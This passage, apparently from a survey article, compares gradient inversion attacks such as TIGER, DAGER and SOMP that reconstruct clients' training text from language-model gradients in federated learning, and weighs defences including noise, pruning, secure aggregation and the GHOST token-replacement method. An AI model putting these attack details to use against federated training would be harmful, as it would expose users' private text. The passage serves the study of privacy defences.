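TIGER also works on models where each vector depends on the whole text. For these models, it searches for all the tokens at once and adds a penalty if the recovered vectors fail to cover part of the gradient's space. Without this penalty, it often returned the same text several times. On EmbeddingGemma, a Google encoder for text search, it scored 60.3 for 16 passages, compared with 23.3 for LAMP. This version is more sensitive to noise. For a single passage, adding noise with σ = 0.00001 cut its score from 90.8 to 48.1.

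TIGER still fails when the tokens outnumber the dimensions. The attacks also differ in what the attacker must know besides the model's parameters, one client's update and the number of texts in the batch.

| Attack | Further knowledge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| TAG | Labels, and the length of every text | Word order, and batches of more than one text |
| LAMP | Labels, and the length of every text | Batches of more than one text |
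| GRAB | The longest text's length, and the dropout settings | Large batches |
| DAGER | None | Noise, and more tokens than dimensions |
| SOMP | None | Noise |
| TIGER | The length of every text | More tokens than dimensions |

### Noise, pruning and aggregation as defences

To protect itself from the server, a client has to add noise to the gradient before sending it. How much noise it can add without losing much accuracy depends on the model. Petrov and colleagues found that noise with σ = 0.001 lowered a GPT-2 sentiment classifier's accuracy from over 87% to below 80%. Gemma 3 kept nearly all its accuracy on a question-answering task until σ exceeded 0.01, which is ten times the highest level at which Kalikman and colleagues tested the TIGER attack. Gemma's users could apparently add much more noise than TIGER has been shown to withstand.

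SOMP is less robust. For a single review sentence on GPT-2, its Rouge-1 fell from 78.1 at σ = 0.00001 to 9.6 at σ = 0.0005.

Kalikman and colleagues describe their noise as in the style of differential privacy, but it carries no formal guarantee because they did not limit the size of each record's gradient before adding it. Feng and colleagues did limit gradient size when they trained BERT to judge whether sentences were grammatical. They measured the model's performance with a correlation that is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing. The strongest noise lowered this correlation from 0.77 to 0.25, yet ε was still about 2.4 million, far too high for a useful guarantee.

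Pruning, in which the client sets most of the gradient to zero, protected against older attacks but not against GRAB. When the client pruned 99% of the gradient, the classifier's correlation fell to 0.45, but one version of GRAB still had a Rouge-1 of 67.1.

Secure aggregation uses cryptography so that the server receives only the sum of the clients' updates. For the attacker, this combines many small batches into one large one. If 100 clients each train on 50 tokens, the sum covers 5,000 tokens, more than Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions, so DAGER's check should fail. Kalikman and colleagues list secure aggregation among the defences they did not test. Secure aggregation may offer less protection from a malicious server. *Panning for Gold in Federated Learning* (Chu, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack by such a server, designed for very large sums.

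### Replacing the tokens before training

*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents GHOST, a defence that changes the training text instead of modifying the gradient directly. For each token, GHOST takes the 70 or so tokens with the nearest vectors and discards those that are too close in meaning, such as other forms of the same word. From the rest, it chooses replacements that keep the model's internal values close to those for the original sentence. The client then trains on the altered text.

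In one example, "The compromise apparently ends six months of stalled negotiations" becomes "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions". Even a perfect attack recovers only the second sentence. With this kind of replacement, DAGER's Rouge-1 score against the original text fell from 100 to 4 for single emails on GPT-2.

DAGER still scored 100 in the same test with pruning. This is hard to explain if the pruning affected the matrices DAGER uses, since setting random entries to zero would move their columns out of the tokens' space.

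Word overlap overstates the protection because replacement words can still reveal information about the original text. An attacker could guess "ends" from "concluded", and could tell from "THREE" that the original contained a number. Feng, Ma and colleagues also considered attackers who know how GHOST chooses replacements and try to reverse them, and report that the defence remained effective.

This protection reduces accuracy. A BERT model trained on altered film reviews classified 82% of new ones correctly, compared with 92% after training on the originals. For tweets sorted into three classes, accuracy fell from 76% to 63%.

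It is less clear how much training on altered text harms models that generate text. Feng, Ma and colleagues measured this with perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average. Llama 2's perplexity on emails was 3.4 after training on the originals and 5.6 after training on altered text. But they also list a perplexity of 7.4 million before this training, and guessing evenly among the model's 32,000 tokens would give only 32,000. Something other than the emails, perhaps the padding after short texts, must have dominated that measurement. If training on any text removes the problem, the small difference between 3.4 and 5.6 is weak evidence of how well the model learned from the altered emails.
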